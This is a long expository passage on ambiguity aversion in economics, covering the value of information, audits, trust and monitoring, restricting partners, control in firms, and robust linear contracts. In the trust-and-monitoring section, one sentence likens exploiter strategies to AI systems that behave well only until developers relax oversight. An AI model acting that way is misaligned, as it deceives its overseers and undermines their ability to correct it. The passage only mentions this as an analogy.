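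News about a partner can have the same effect. Partner A cooperates half the time, so trusting A is worth 5. Suppose an acquaintance offers to predict what A will do today. The acquaintance may be a friend or may want to mislead the player, so the chance that the prediction is right is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Whichever action the acquaintance predicts, the probability that A cooperates is then between 0.2 and 0.8. A maxmin player who updates every probability by Bayes's rule will therefore value trusting A at 2 after either prediction and take the outside option, which is worth 4. Before hearing the prediction, the player would pay up to 1 to avoid it.

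Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite this kind of refusal as evidence that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the refusal reflects a trade-off between information and commitment, not an objection to information as such. A player who hears the tip loses the ability to stick to their plan. If the player could sign a contract with A before hearing the tip, the tip would do no harm.

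Siniscalchi shows with another version of the urn that the two can cancel out exactly. A player chooses between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on black alone, for a prize of 10, and may first learn whether the ball is yellow. With a binding plan, they could bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it isn't, which amounts to a bet on "black or yellow" and guarantees an expected payoff of 20/3. Without a binding plan, they know that they will switch to red if they learn the ball isn't yellow, so they end up with "red or yellow". That guarantees an expected payoff of only 10/3, the same as without the information.

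Al-Najjar and Weinstein are unconvinced by the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a physical craving, whereas an ambiguity-averse player could simply change the way of thinking that makes commitment attractive. Siniscalchi answers that if people keep these preferences after thinking them over, theorists who object are only expressing their own taste. The order of events matters when designing a monitoring system, because a player who expects to overreact to unreliable news may want to commit to a partner before receiving it.

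The experimental evidence is mixed. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, found that people place a negative value on information that prevents hedging, and that this correlates with ambiguity aversion. The bet on "black or yellow" is a hedge because the unknown numbers of black and yellow balls always add up to 60. Learning that the ball isn't yellow removes that protection.

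Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested a case closer to the acquaintance's tip. Their subjects bet on an urn with known odds and received a message whose truthfulness depended on a draw from an Ellsberg urn. Ambiguity-averse subjects didn't change their valuations of the bet, though standard models predict that they would value it less. If people treat partners the same way, they will mostly ignore gossip of unknown reliability about a partner they know well, and have no reason to pay to avoid it.

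### Audits and growing trust

An audit comes too late to prevent a loss, so its value depends on how much the player can recover and how the partner responds to the prospect of being audited. If audits raised B's lowest probability of cooperating from 0.3 to 0.6, a maxmin player would pay up to 2 for them. If they raised it only to 0.4, the player would pay nothing, because staying out would do as well.

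In long relationships, the player must also decide how often to look. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring and ask when it pays. They simulate a population of 100 players who meet in pairs for an average of 50 rounds and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 a round, mutual defection pays 0, and finding out what the partner did costs 0.25 in most of the simulations. There are five strategies:

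- Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors never check.
- Tit-for-tat players cooperate at first, then copy their partner's last move, and so must check every round.
- Trusters play tit-for-tat until they have seen enough cooperation, here three rounds' worth. They then cooperate and check with probability 0.25 each round. If they catch a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat for good.
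- Exploiters cooperate until a truster would relax, and then always defect.

Over 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, a tit-for-tat player spends 12.5 on checking, while a truster spends only about 3.7. But an exploiter can take advantage of a truster for about four rounds, on average, before the truster catches it.

Whether trusters increase cooperation depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always tempting, adding trusters and exploiters increased cooperation at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues tried, and trusters were the most common type at intermediate costs. In the stag hunt, trusters were also fairly common but did not increase cooperation, because unconditional cooperators did just as well without paying for checks.

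This changes if players sometimes do the opposite of what they intend. A single mistake between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long series of retaliations, but a truster who isn't checking never notices the mistake. With these errors, trusters increased cooperation even in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, they increased it most when players made errors 2 to 3 percent of the time. Lowering the probability of checking from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. But Perret and colleagues fixed the checking rate and the threshold for trust in advance, so the model doesn't show which values would evolve.

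None of these players has any attitude toward ambiguity. They watch new partners closely and familiar ones less because checking is costly and strategies that limit it spread. An ambiguity-averse player might behave the same way, so we can't infer the cause from a decline in monitoring over time. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which monitoring fell when it cost more and in later rounds, as we would expect under either explanation. They also liken exploiters to AI systems that behave well only until their developers relax oversight.

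### Keeping the odds of an audit secret

A partner may face ambiguity about how closely the player is watching, and the player can use this. Suppose a policyholder who files a false claim gains 10 if the insurer doesn't audit it and pays a fine of 10 if the insurer does. Let utility equal payoff. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of an audit is below one half. If the insurer announces that it audits 40 percent of claims, everyone cheats. If it says nothing and a policyholder thinks the rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, a maxmin policyholder acts as if it were 60 percent and stays honest, so the insurer deters fraud without any extra audits.

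Economists had nevertheless long recommended that insurers publicly commit to a high audit rate. The insurer in this example could eliminate fraud by announcing that it will audit half of all claims. But once nobody cheats, audits are a waste of money, so the announcement is credible only if the insurer can't go back on it. Lang and Wambach (2013), in *The fog of fraud*, ask whether an insurer would make such a commitment even if it cost nothing, and find that it may prefer not to announce its audit rate.

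In their model, set out in full in Lang's *Contracting in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2012), auditing is cheap for some insurers and expensive for others, and policyholders don't know which kind they have. Suppose an audit costs 4 at one insurer and 9 at the other, and each keeps the fines it collects. Of every 100 policyholders, 20 have a genuine loss. If the insurers stay silent, the cheap auditor checks every claim and the expensive one checks none. Most of the 80 policyholders without a loss are then too wary to cheat, but 8 do.

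| Cost per 100 policyholders, beyond genuine claims | Announces that it audits half | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with cheap audits | 40 | 32 |
| Insurer with expensive audits | 90 | 80 |

Both auditors prefer to announce nothing. The expensive auditor saves the cost of 10 audits and pays out 8 false claims instead, and it benefits from policyholders' fear that it might be the cheap one. The cheap auditor does more audits than it would have announced, but the fines more than cover the cost of the extra ones.

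This result depends on ambiguity aversion. If policyholders didn't mind ambiguity and put the chance of having the thorough insurer at 40 percent, they would all find a false claim worthwhile. Risk aversion alone wouldn't produce the same result, because it makes fraud less attractive whether or not the insurer announces its audit rate. Auditing claims at random isn't enough either, since policyholders who know an insurer's costs could work out how often it will audit. Lang and Wambach also show that competition need not force insurers to reveal their rates. Under certain conditions, policyholders are better off too, because insurers can offer them better contracts.

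Insurers publish very little about their audits, and Lang notes that the US tax authority has gone to court to keep its auditing procedures secret. This secrecy is consistent with the model, but it could also be meant to hide which claims look suspicious. Its effect may also fade, since people who file many claims can see how often their claims are audited.

In an experiment on lying, *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* found that vague statements about fines deterred people more than precise ones. People may expect higher fines when nobody states the average, or they may dislike not knowing what their own fine would be. Caution in trust games has similar possible explanations. Openness can also deter people. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research in which auditors may prevent financial fraud by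 signaling how they plan to conduct a strategic audit. The two approaches may be compatible, because auditors can signal their plans without revealing how likely they are to examine any particular transaction.

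## When ambiguity makes restricting a partner attractive

A bank can monitor a borrower by reading its accounts every month, or restrict it with a loan clause that forbids the borrower to sell its factory. The clause protects the bank even if the bank has no idea how likely a sale would otherwise be, so restriction should appeal to players who can't put a probability on what a partner will do.

### Banning the worst action

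Suppose a partner can give the player 10, 6 or 0, and the outside option is worth 4. If a maxmin player thinks any mix of the three is possible, they value the deal at 0 and take the 4. Banning the 0 would guarantee them at least 6 from the deal, which is 2 more than the outside option, so they would pay up to 2 for the ban.

A player who knows that the partner gives 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 already values the deal at 8.1. If the partner chooses between 10 and 6 in the same proportion as before, the ban raises that value to 8.53, a gain of only about 0.43.

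The ban can't hurt either player as long as it leaves the partner's other choices alone. Let $q$ be the probability of the banned action, $w$ its payoff to the player, and $E$ the average payoff when the partner does something else. The ban then changes the value of the deal by

$$E-\big[q\,w+(1-q)\,E\big]=q\,(E-w)$$

If $w$ is the lowest payoff, this is nonnegative under every distribution the player thinks possible, so the lowest expected payoff can't fall either. (A partner who was certain to choose the banned action must now do something at least as good for the player.) The ban is harmless even without ambiguity, but ambiguity can make it much more valuable.

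Other players fall between these two because they have a best guess but doubt it. The table uses Eichberger and Kelsey's formula for a fully pessimistic player whose best guess is the probabilities above.

| Doubt $\delta$ | Value without the ban | Value with the ban | Most the player would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 8.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 6.48 | 8.02 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 4.05 | 7.26 | 3.21 |
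| 0.8 | 4 (stays out) | 6.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 4 (stays out) | 6.00 | 2.00 |

The price peaks at about 3.25, where the player is indifferent between the unrestricted deal and the outside option. As ambiguity widens further, it falls to 2, whereas the price of an inspection falls to zero. The prices differ because a ban improves the worst case, while an inspection lets the player escape it.

A completely ignorant maxmin player would be just as happy with a contract that forced the partner to give exactly 6, because they give no weight to the possibility of 10. The player with known probabilities would lose 2.1 under that contract compared with no restriction. Almost anyone would accept a free ban on the 0, so being willing to give up the 10 as well is better evidence of ambiguity aversion. However, someone convinced that the partner would give 0 would also give up the 10.

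### An unknown action, a leaky ban and a resentful partner

The player needs a complete list of the partner's actions. If the partner has another way to give 0 that the player never thought of, the ban achieves nothing and the guarantee stays at 4. For example, if a firm forbids its supplier to subcontract, the supplier may deliver late instead. The firm could permit only the actions it lists, but then it also gives up any good action it failed to imagine. Contract theorists have looked for payment schemes that work without a complete list.

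The ban must also work reliably. If it blocks the 0 with probability $r$ and the partner may give 0 whenever it fails, the deal guarantees $6r$, which beats the outside option only if $r$ is above two thirds. A player who knows only that the ban works between 60 and 100 percent of the time values the deal at 3.6 and stays out. This player has replaced ambiguity about the partner with ambiguity about the ban, and may need to pay for monitoring as well.

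The most doubtful assumption is that the partner doesn't respond to the ban. A partner who resents it may give 10 less often. The player with known probabilities is worse off with the ban once the chance of 10 falls from about 63 percent to below 52.5 percent. The completely ignorant player can't lose this way, because they never counted on more than 6. But most players know something about their partners. A maxmin player who is sure of getting 10 at least 70 percent of the time, and knows nothing else, starts with a guarantee of 7. If the ban leads the partner to do the least the ban allows, the guarantee drops to 6.

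### Taking over the decision

A player can also restrict a partner by making the decision instead. In *Uncertainty, Disagreement, and Allocation of Control in Firms*, Dicks and Fulghieri (2022) study a large shareholder who either keeps control of a firm's investments ("strong governance") or leaves them to the manager ("weak governance").

The firm owns one type of risky asset, A. It will soon get a chance to buy either more of A or some of a second type, B, and the two are equally likely. Each unit pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Shareholder and manager both follow the maxmin rule and consider the same set of probabilities. In the version that Dicks and Fulghieri solve, a higher chance of success for one asset means a lower chance for the other, with the product of the two fixed. Someone who holds $w_A$ units of A and $w_B$ of B then acts as if A's chance of success were

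$$p_A=\bar p\,\sqrt{\frac{w_B}{w_A}}$$

unless this falls outside the range they think possible, in which case they use the nearest end of it. Here $\bar p$ is the chance that a person with equal holdings would use for both assets.

Let $\bar p$ be 0.5 and the range 0.4 to 0.625. The manager's wealth is all in the firm, so the manager worries most about A and acts as if its chance were 0.4. A shareholder with equal amounts of A and B uses 0.5. They have the same information and the same attitude to ambiguity, but they disagree about A's chance because their wealth is invested differently.

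They therefore want different investments. Suppose $I$ units of either asset cost $I^2/20$. A person who didn't mind ambiguity would buy 5 units, whichever asset was on offer. The manager buys only 4 units of A. How much B the manager buys depends on how much A the firm already has, because B protects against A's failure:

| Firm's existing units of A | Manager buys, if the chance is in A | Manager buys, if the chance is in B |
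|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.25 |

Handing over control protects the shareholder from their later pessimism. A shareholder who keeps control becomes pessimistic about whichever asset the firm can buy, since buying it would unbalance their own holdings. If they own 80 percent of the firm and hold 20 units of each asset in total, they buy only about 4.6 units. Before the opportunity arrived, when it could still have been in A or B, they would have wanted to commit to buying 5.

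The next table shows how much the investment adds to the shareholder's lowest expected wealth. The shareholder starts with equal amounts of A and B, counting their share of the firm's assets.

| Shareholder's units of each asset | Keeps control | Delegates; firm has 1 unit of A | Delegates; firm has 5 | Delegates; firm has 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.916 | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.944 |
| 60 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.947 |
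| 200 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.948 |

In the middle row, the shareholder keeps control when the firm's existing assets are very small or very large and delegates when they are in between. Dicks and Fulghieri read this as a life cycle in which governance is strong in young and mature firms and weak in mid-life. They also find that owners of highly productive firms should delegate, because those firms invest more, which upsets the owner's balance more.

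As the firm becomes a smaller part of the shareholder's wealth, moving down the table, the shareholder comes to prefer control. A single project then barely affects their holdings, so they invest close to 5 units themselves and have little to gain from delegating. A shareholder who puts more of their other wealth into B also wants more control, partly because their worries then differ more from the manager's. Dicks and Fulghieri therefore expect generalist venture capital funds to supervise their firms more tightly than specialist funds do.

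### Why weak governance goes with opacity

A shareholder who delegates is better off not knowing which asset the manager bought. For the shareholder with 20 units of each asset and a firm with 5 units of A, the investment adds 0.979 if they remain uninformed but only 0.905 if they find out. An uninformed shareholder fears a single worst case that must cover both possibilities, and what is bad for A is good for B. An informed one fears the worst case for whichever asset the manager bought. Since they can't act on the news, it only makes them more fearful. A shareholder who keeps control does need to know, so in this model strong governance goes with transparency.

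Dicks and Fulghieri cite the extra return on shares around earnings announcements as evidence that investors avoid information. But prices often jump on those days, so investors who merely dislike risk might also demand an extra return.

This model gives less support than it first appears to for the prediction that ambiguity-averse players restrict their partners. It contains no strategic ambiguity, because the shareholder is unsure about the assets but knows exactly what the manager will do. Control is also attractive because of the manager's aversion to ambiguity, not the shareholder's. If only the manager is averse, the shareholder always keeps control. If only the shareholder is averse, they always delegate, because the manager then buys the 5 units that the shareholder wanted in advance.

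Dicks and Fulghieri also assume that the manager's wealth is tied up in the firm and that no contract can resolve the disagreement. A contract that gave the manager some exposure to B would narrow the disagreement and so reduce the need for control.

### Wanting control without ambiguity

People can want control simply because they are sure they are right. Van den Steen (2010), in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, assumes that people start from different beliefs about the best course of action and that each assigns definite probabilities. Suppose exactly one of two plans will work, and success pays 10. The player is 70 percent sure of the first plan, and the partner is 70 percent sure of the second. The player expects 7 from deciding and 3 from letting the partner decide, so control is worth 4 to the player. If both were 90 percent sure, it would be worth 8.

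In Van den Steen's analysis, whoever controls a project should also receive its income, so one person should end up with all of both. If the partner decides, half the income is worth 1.5 to the player but 3.5 to the partner, so the partner can buy the player's half at a price both would accept.

Greater uncertainty can produce more disagreement, which in Van den Steen's model makes control more valuable. The argument for banning the worst action also implies more restriction when a player knows less. So a finding that owners keep tighter control in uncertain industries would fit both explanations.

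A better test would change what people own. In Dicks and Fulghieri's model, a shareholder who receives more of asset B becomes more pessimistic about B, whereas beliefs that people start with should not depend on their holdings. An experimenter could assign holdings at random, ask for forecasts, and see who pays for control. Bets for and against each asset might also reveal ambiguity aversion, but only if people judged the bets separately from what they already owned, because a small bet barely changes the worst case for a large portfolio.

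Delegation and secrecy could provide further evidence. Dicks and Fulghieri note that if the shareholder and manager disagreed only because they started with different beliefs, the shareholder would always keep control. In their model, the shareholder may delegate even while foreseeing a disagreement, and would then pay not to hear what the manager did. Delegation alone wouldn't be conclusive, since owners may also delegate because managers often know more. It would be harder to explain with a single probability why a shareholder would pay to avoid news they were free to ignore.

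### How people respond to being restricted

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) provides the best-known evidence on how partners respond to being restricted. In the experiment, an agent starts with 120 units of money and a principal with none. The principal receives 2 units for every unit the agent gives up. The principal can let the agent decide how much to give or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 units in different versions. A selfish agent gives nothing, or the minimum if there is one, so a principal who expected only selfishness would always impose it.

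Most hired agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10 units, 57 percent gave less and 25 percent gave more, presumably in many cases because the minimum forced them to. Those who gave less told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) repeated the 10-unit version with 38 pairs of students in Massachusetts. They also ran a version with 53 groups of three, in which an outsider with nothing at stake decided whether to impose the minimum. In both studies, hired agents stated what they would give with and without the minimum. The table shows how much more they gave without it, with the 95 percent confidence intervals that Burdin and colleagues calculated for both experiments.

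| Experiment | Who could impose the minimum | Minimum | Extra given without it | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and Falk | Principal | 5 | 12.9 | 8.5 to 17.4 |
| Kosfeld and Falk | Principal | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.2 |
| Kosfeld and Falk | Principal | 20 | 1.3 | −3.1 to 5.7 |
| Burdin and colleagues | Principal | 10 | 3.8 | −0.7 to 8.2 |
| Burdin and colleagues | Outsider | 10 | −5.1 | −6.5 to −3.7 |

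In the original experiment, low minimums did the most harm because they offended people without forcing them to give much. The students in Massachusetts gave an average of 17.5 units with the minimum and 21.2 without it, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues had repeated the experiment four times in 2012. According to Burdin and colleagues, many hired agents in those repetitions again gave less under control, but this loss no longer outweighed the extra amount that the minimum forced others to give. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

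Only 2 of the 53 gave less when an outsider imposed the minimum, which suggests that the reaction was not simply a dislike of losing freedom. Hired agents gave about the same with a minimum whoever imposed it, 17.5 units for the principal's and 18.0 for the outsider's. Without a minimum, they gave 21.2 when the principal had chosen to trust them and only 12.9 when the outsider had made the choice. Burdin and colleagues conclude that people reward trust more than they punish control. However, the groups were small, and the difference between 21.2 and 12.9 was only just significant.

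In Massachusetts, trust brought a higher average, but at least a quarter of hired agents gave nothing without the minimum. A principal who cares about the average could therefore choose to trust, while a maxmin principal with no idea what to expect would impose the minimum, which guarantees 10 units however much the hired agent resents it. There, 63 percent of principals imposed the minimum, as did 57 to 83 percent in Ziegelmeyer's repetitions, compared with 29 percent in the original experiment. Ambiguity aversion could be one reason, but a principal who disliked risk, or who expected most people to be selfish, would do the same.

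*Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020) found that people who played over the internet rewarded trust less than people who played in a laboratory, apparently because of greater social distance. Control also worked better on the internet players. Principals often chose the strictest control available, which also earned them the most. If strangers respond as the internet players did, restriction does the least harm with unfamiliar partners, who are also the hardest to predict.

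Experiments outside the laboratory disagree about whether control has hidden costs. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, found little sign of them among nearly 3,000 households. But Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, found that online workers performed worse after their employer introduced a control mechanism into an existing work relationship. Workers who cared about more than money accounted for most of the decline, and performance fell on difficult tasks but not on simple ones. If difficult work is also the hardest to reduce to a list of forbidden actions, an employer who restricts the workers doing it may lose their goodwill without getting much of a guarantee in return.

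## Why not knowing what a hired agent can do favors simple contracts

A principal who can't list everything a hired agent might do wrong can't forbid it all, but can still choose how to pay the agent. The principal sees the output but not the actions that produced it, a problem economists call hidden action or moral hazard, so pay can depend only on output. The case for simple contracts depends on which way of paying guarantees the principal the highest minimum payoff when the agent may have options the principal has never thought of.

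### Why the standard contract is intricate

Suppose a project can yield 0, 100 or 200. The hired agent can work, at a personal cost of 25, or idle at no cost. The principal and the agent care only about average earnings, pay can't be negative, and an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 200 | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
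| Idle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |

If the principal knows all this, the cheapest way to get the hired agent to work is to pay only for an output of 200, which idling never produces. A bonus of 100 is enough, because a hired agent who works earns it a quarter of the time, so on average it just covers the cost of 25. The principal then keeps 75 on average. A fixed share of output is more expensive because it also rewards idling. The share would have to be at least 27.8 percent, which would leave the principal with at most 72.2 on average.

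Now suppose idling yields 200 with probability 0.05 and never yields 100. Its expected output is still 10, but the best contract now pays 50 for an output of 100 and nothing for 200. The principal is paying for evidence of work, and 100 is now stronger evidence than 200 because idling never produces it.

Rigotti (2001) points out in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* that contracts in standard models often set a different payment for every level of output, and that a small change in the assumed probabilities can change the whole shape of the contract. By contrast, many real labor contracts consist of just a wage and a bonus.

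### The guarantee of a share

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, supposes that the principal knows some of the actions the hired agent can take, including each action's cost to the agent and the probabilities of the outputs it might produce, but thinks the agent may have others. The principal can't assign probabilities to what those might be, and so judges each contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest expected profit it could yield whatever other actions the agent has.

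A linear contract has a good guarantee even when the principal knows very little. Let $s$ be the hired agent's share of output, and suppose the principal knows one action with expected output $E$ and cost $c$. That action would leave the hired agent with $sE-c$ after costs. A hired agent who does something else must find it at least as good. Since no action has a negative cost, their expected pay is at least $sE-c$ whatever they do. The principal keeps $(1-s)/s$ for every unit of pay, so

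$$\text{principal's expected payoff}\;\ge\;\frac{1-s}{s}\,(sE-c)=(1-s)\left(E-\frac{c}{s}\right)$$

A larger share leaves the principal with less of the output but gives the hired agent more reason to produce it. The guarantee is highest at $s=\sqrt{c/E}$, where it equals $(\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c})^2$. In the example, $E$ is 100 and $c$ is 25, so the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25. The worst case is that the agent has an action the principal doesn't know about, which costs the agent nothing and has an expected output just above 50. The agent prefers this action because it pays slightly more than the 25 they would have left after the cost of working. The principal then also gets about 25, instead of the 50 they would get if the agent worked.

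A principal who knows several actions should base the contract on the one with the largest $\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c}$, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose the hired agent could also do a quicker job that costs 9 and has an expected output of 81. Its surplus is 72, less than the full job's 75, but a contract based on it pays the agent one third of output and guarantees the principal 36.

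### How an unknown action defeats a bonus

Suppose the contract again pays a bonus of 100 for an output of 200, but the hired agent can take a costless gamble as well as the two original actions. The gamble yields 200 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Working leaves the agent with nothing after costs, while the gamble earns them 1 on average, so they gamble, and the principal's expected payoff falls from 75 to 1. If the contract instead paid the agent half of the output, the gamble would still earn them 1 on average, but working would leave them with 25 after costs, so they would work.

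A different bonus helps only a little. The third and fourth rows of the table show the bonus with the best guarantee for each threshold.

| Contract | Principal's payoff if the hired agent can only work or idle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 27.8 percent of output | 72.2 | 7.2 |
| 100 for an output of 200 | 75.0 | 0 |
| 141 for an output of 200 | 64.6 | 4.3 |
| 58 for an output of 100 or 200 | 56.7 | 13.4 |
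| Half of output | 50.0 | 25.0 |

If there are no unknown actions, the contract with the better guarantee earns the principal 50, a third less than the 75 the standard contract would have earned.

### Why no other contract does better

Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear contract. The bonus of 141 illustrates the proof. Under it, the agent can net 10.4 by working, so any action they choose must pay them at least that much on average. The worst such action for the principal is a costless gamble between outputs of 0 and 200. On a graph of pay against output, the gamble's possible results lie on the straight line from zero pay at an output of 0 to pay of 141 at an output of 200.

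Replacing the bonus with that line gives the hired agent 70.7 percent of output. The principal keeps as much per unit of pay as in the worst case under the bonus. But the new contract also pays for an output of 100, so working is worth 45.7 to the agent instead of 10.4. The principal's guarantee rises from 4.3 to 18.9, and lowering the agent's share to one half raises it to 25.

The same steps work for any contract with a worthwhile guarantee. The principal finds the worst action, then draws a straight line that passes through the point for that action's expected output and expected pay and lies on or above the contract at every output. Paying according to this line gives a guarantee at least as good as the original contract's. If the line includes a fixed payment at zero output, the principal can drop that payment without changing the hired agent's incentives.

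In many of the earlier examples, a pessimist with one definite belief would act like a maxmin player. Here, no single belief about the agent's possible actions explains the principal's caution. A principal who was sure the agent had a costless action with an expected output of 50 would offer a tiny share and keep almost 50. Carroll shows that for any definite list of actions, some contract would give the principal more than the guarantee. The worst case depends on the contract, which the principal has to choose first.

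The theorem also requires a minimum payment to the hired agent. If pay could be negative, the principal could charge the agent 75 for the project and let the agent keep all the output. The model fits poorly if the agent might steal the output, because then there may be no contract that guarantees the principal anything. Offering a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee, but choosing one at random might, and Carroll leaves open what the best random choice would be.

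Linear contracts can do badly when the principal knows more about what the agent can do. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that their worst-case shortfall from the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Knowing the average but not the odds

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents a second main case in which a linear contract has the best guarantee, where the principal knows every action and its expected output but not the probabilities of the possible outputs. The agent's expected pay under a linear contract depends only on expected output, so the missing probabilities don't matter. In the example, a share of 27.8 percent gets the agent to work however output varies around its average, and guarantees the principal 72.2. The bonus for an output of 200 fails if working always yields exactly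 100. The principal therefore loses much less from not knowing the probabilities than from not knowing what the agent can do.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this result to jobs with several tasks, where the best contract pays a fixed rate for the measured result of each task. If the cost of effort rises with its square and the benefit with its square root, such a contract earns the principal 79 percent of what they would get if they could dictate the effort and only had to cover its cost. In *Robust Contract Designs*, where the firm is unsure of the parameters of the output distribution, the best contract is similarly a base payment plus a share, or a series of rising commission rates if the agent is risk-averse.

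*Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts* (Dumav and Khan, 2019) models a principal and a hired agent who both follow the maxmin rule. Neither knows the odds, though the agent may know more than the principal. Under a complicated contract, they may fear different outcomes. For example, if the contract pays only if output is exactly 100, the agent fears an output of 200 as much as an output of 0, while the principal would be delighted with 200. If the agent instead gets a share of output, both fear low output. Dumav and Khan show that aligning their fears in this way gives the principal the best guarantee.

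The best share is again $\sqrt{c/E}$, but $E$ is now the lowest expected output that the principal thinks the action could produce. More ambiguity lowers $E$ and so raises the hired agent's share. If the action costs 25, for example, a fall in $E$ from 100 to 64 raises the share from 50 to 62.5 percent.

### Bonuses in a team

Zuo also considers teams whose members know the expected output for each combination of efforts but not how likely each level of output is. Suppose each of two workers gets a bonus if output reaches 100, and output can't exceed 200. Expected output is 100 if they both work as planned and 90 if one of them does slightly less. Working as planned might produce 0 or 200 with equal probability, while doing slightly less might produce 100 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Then slacking raises the chance of a bonus from 50 to 90 percent. If each worker instead received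 a share of output, slacking would reduce their expected pay whatever the odds.

An affine contract pays a fixed amount plus a fixed share. Zuo proves that if any worker's contract is not affine, zero effort is the only equilibrium that holds under every possible set of odds. The theorem assumes that the team produces nothing if any member makes no effort, and that the odds remain uncertain even when everyone works as hard as possible.

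The theorem sets a stricter test than the maxmin rule, although Zuo describes the result as ambiguity-averse workers being driven to zero effort. An effort level fails the test if anyone would prefer a different one under even one set of odds. A maxmin worker considers only the lowest expected pay for each effort level, and might still work for some bonuses. If the bonus required an output of only 50, for example, an expected output of 100 would guarantee at least a one-in-three chance of getting it. Shares don't guarantee effort either. Nobody can produce anything alone, so zero effort is still an equilibrium, though there may be better ones.

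### Two wages for an uncertain newcomer

A newcomer to a firm may not know the odds, while the owner has watched the work for years. In Rigotti's model, the hired agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution the agent thinks possible, which is the standard of objective rationality described earlier. If neither option passes this test, the agent stays with the outside option, a behavior economists call inertia.

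Rigotti, and later Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), find that the best contract in this situation pays only two amounts, however many levels of output there are. If the higher amount goes to the higher outputs, the contract is a flat wage plus a bonus.

Suppose that working costs the hired agent 25 and yields either 100 or 200 with probability 0.75, while idling yields nothing. The principal knows that 100 is twice as likely as 200, but the hired agent doesn't know how likely each is. A contract that pays 25 for an output of 100 and 50 for 200 costs the principal 25 on average. The hired agent turns it down, because it pays only 18.75 on average if 200 never happens. Paying 33.3 for either output also costs the principal 25 on average, and it covers the hired agent's costs however the 0.75 is divided. Paying extra for 200 would be a waste, since it wouldn't help if 200 never happens, which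 is the case the hired agent worries about.

Selling the project to the agent solves the problem in Carroll's model but not in Rigotti's, even if the agent is rich and doesn't mind risk. Rigotti shows that the agent would not pay a price the principal would accept, and suggests that a firm may belong to whoever faces the least ambiguity about it.

This simple contract pays a bonus when output reaches a threshold, whereas Carroll's pays a share of output. A hired agent could exploit the bonus by taking a gamble that the principal doesn't know is available. Whether ambiguity favors a share or a bonus depends on who faces the ambiguity and what they are uncertain about.

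### When ambiguity makes contracts stranger

Under some kinds of ambiguity, the best contract pays less for success than for failure. In *The principal-agent problem with smooth ambiguity*, Kellner (2017) shows that this can happen when the hired agent knows more about the effects of working than about those of idling. Ghirardato (1994) found something similar in an earlier model.

Kellner uses the smooth rule, but the maxmin rule makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a project either succeeds or fails. Working succeeds 21 percent of the time, while idling succeeds between 0 and 40 percent of the time. The hired agent's utility is the cube root of pay, working costs 1.9 units of utility, and the outside option is worth 6. Two contracts just persuade the hired agent to take the job and work:

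| Contract | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Average cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | 3,407 | 216 | 886 |
| Reversed bonus | 0 | 1,000 | 790 |

The reversed bonus pays the agent only if the project fails. The agent works because they fear that the project would succeed 40 percent of the time if they idled, and working makes success less likely than that. Because the agent is risk-averse, a good chance of 1,000 costs less to provide than a small chance of a very large sum. But if the principal thinks the project would succeed 20 percent of the time on average when the agent idles, working adds only one percentage point, so the principal would offer this contract only if success were extremely valuable.

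Kellner shows that a reversed bonus is never best if working is at least as ambiguous as idling, or if every success rate the hired agent thinks possible for idling is below the average rate for working. But these results cover only projects with two possible outcomes. With three outcomes, the best contract can still be peculiar.

Suppose a salesperson has two potential customers. Without marketing, each buys with probability 0.3. Marketing raises the first customer's probability to 0.5 and the second's to an unknown figure that is 0.5 on average. The chance of exactly one sale is then 0.5 whatever the second customer's probability is, up from 0.42 without marketing. The chances of no sales and of two sales depend on the unknown probability, so they are ambiguous. A bonus for exactly one sale therefore rewards marketing without exposing the salesperson to any ambiguity. If ambiguity and the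 salesperson's aversion to it are strong enough relative to the salesperson's aversion to risk, the best contract pays the most for exactly one sale.

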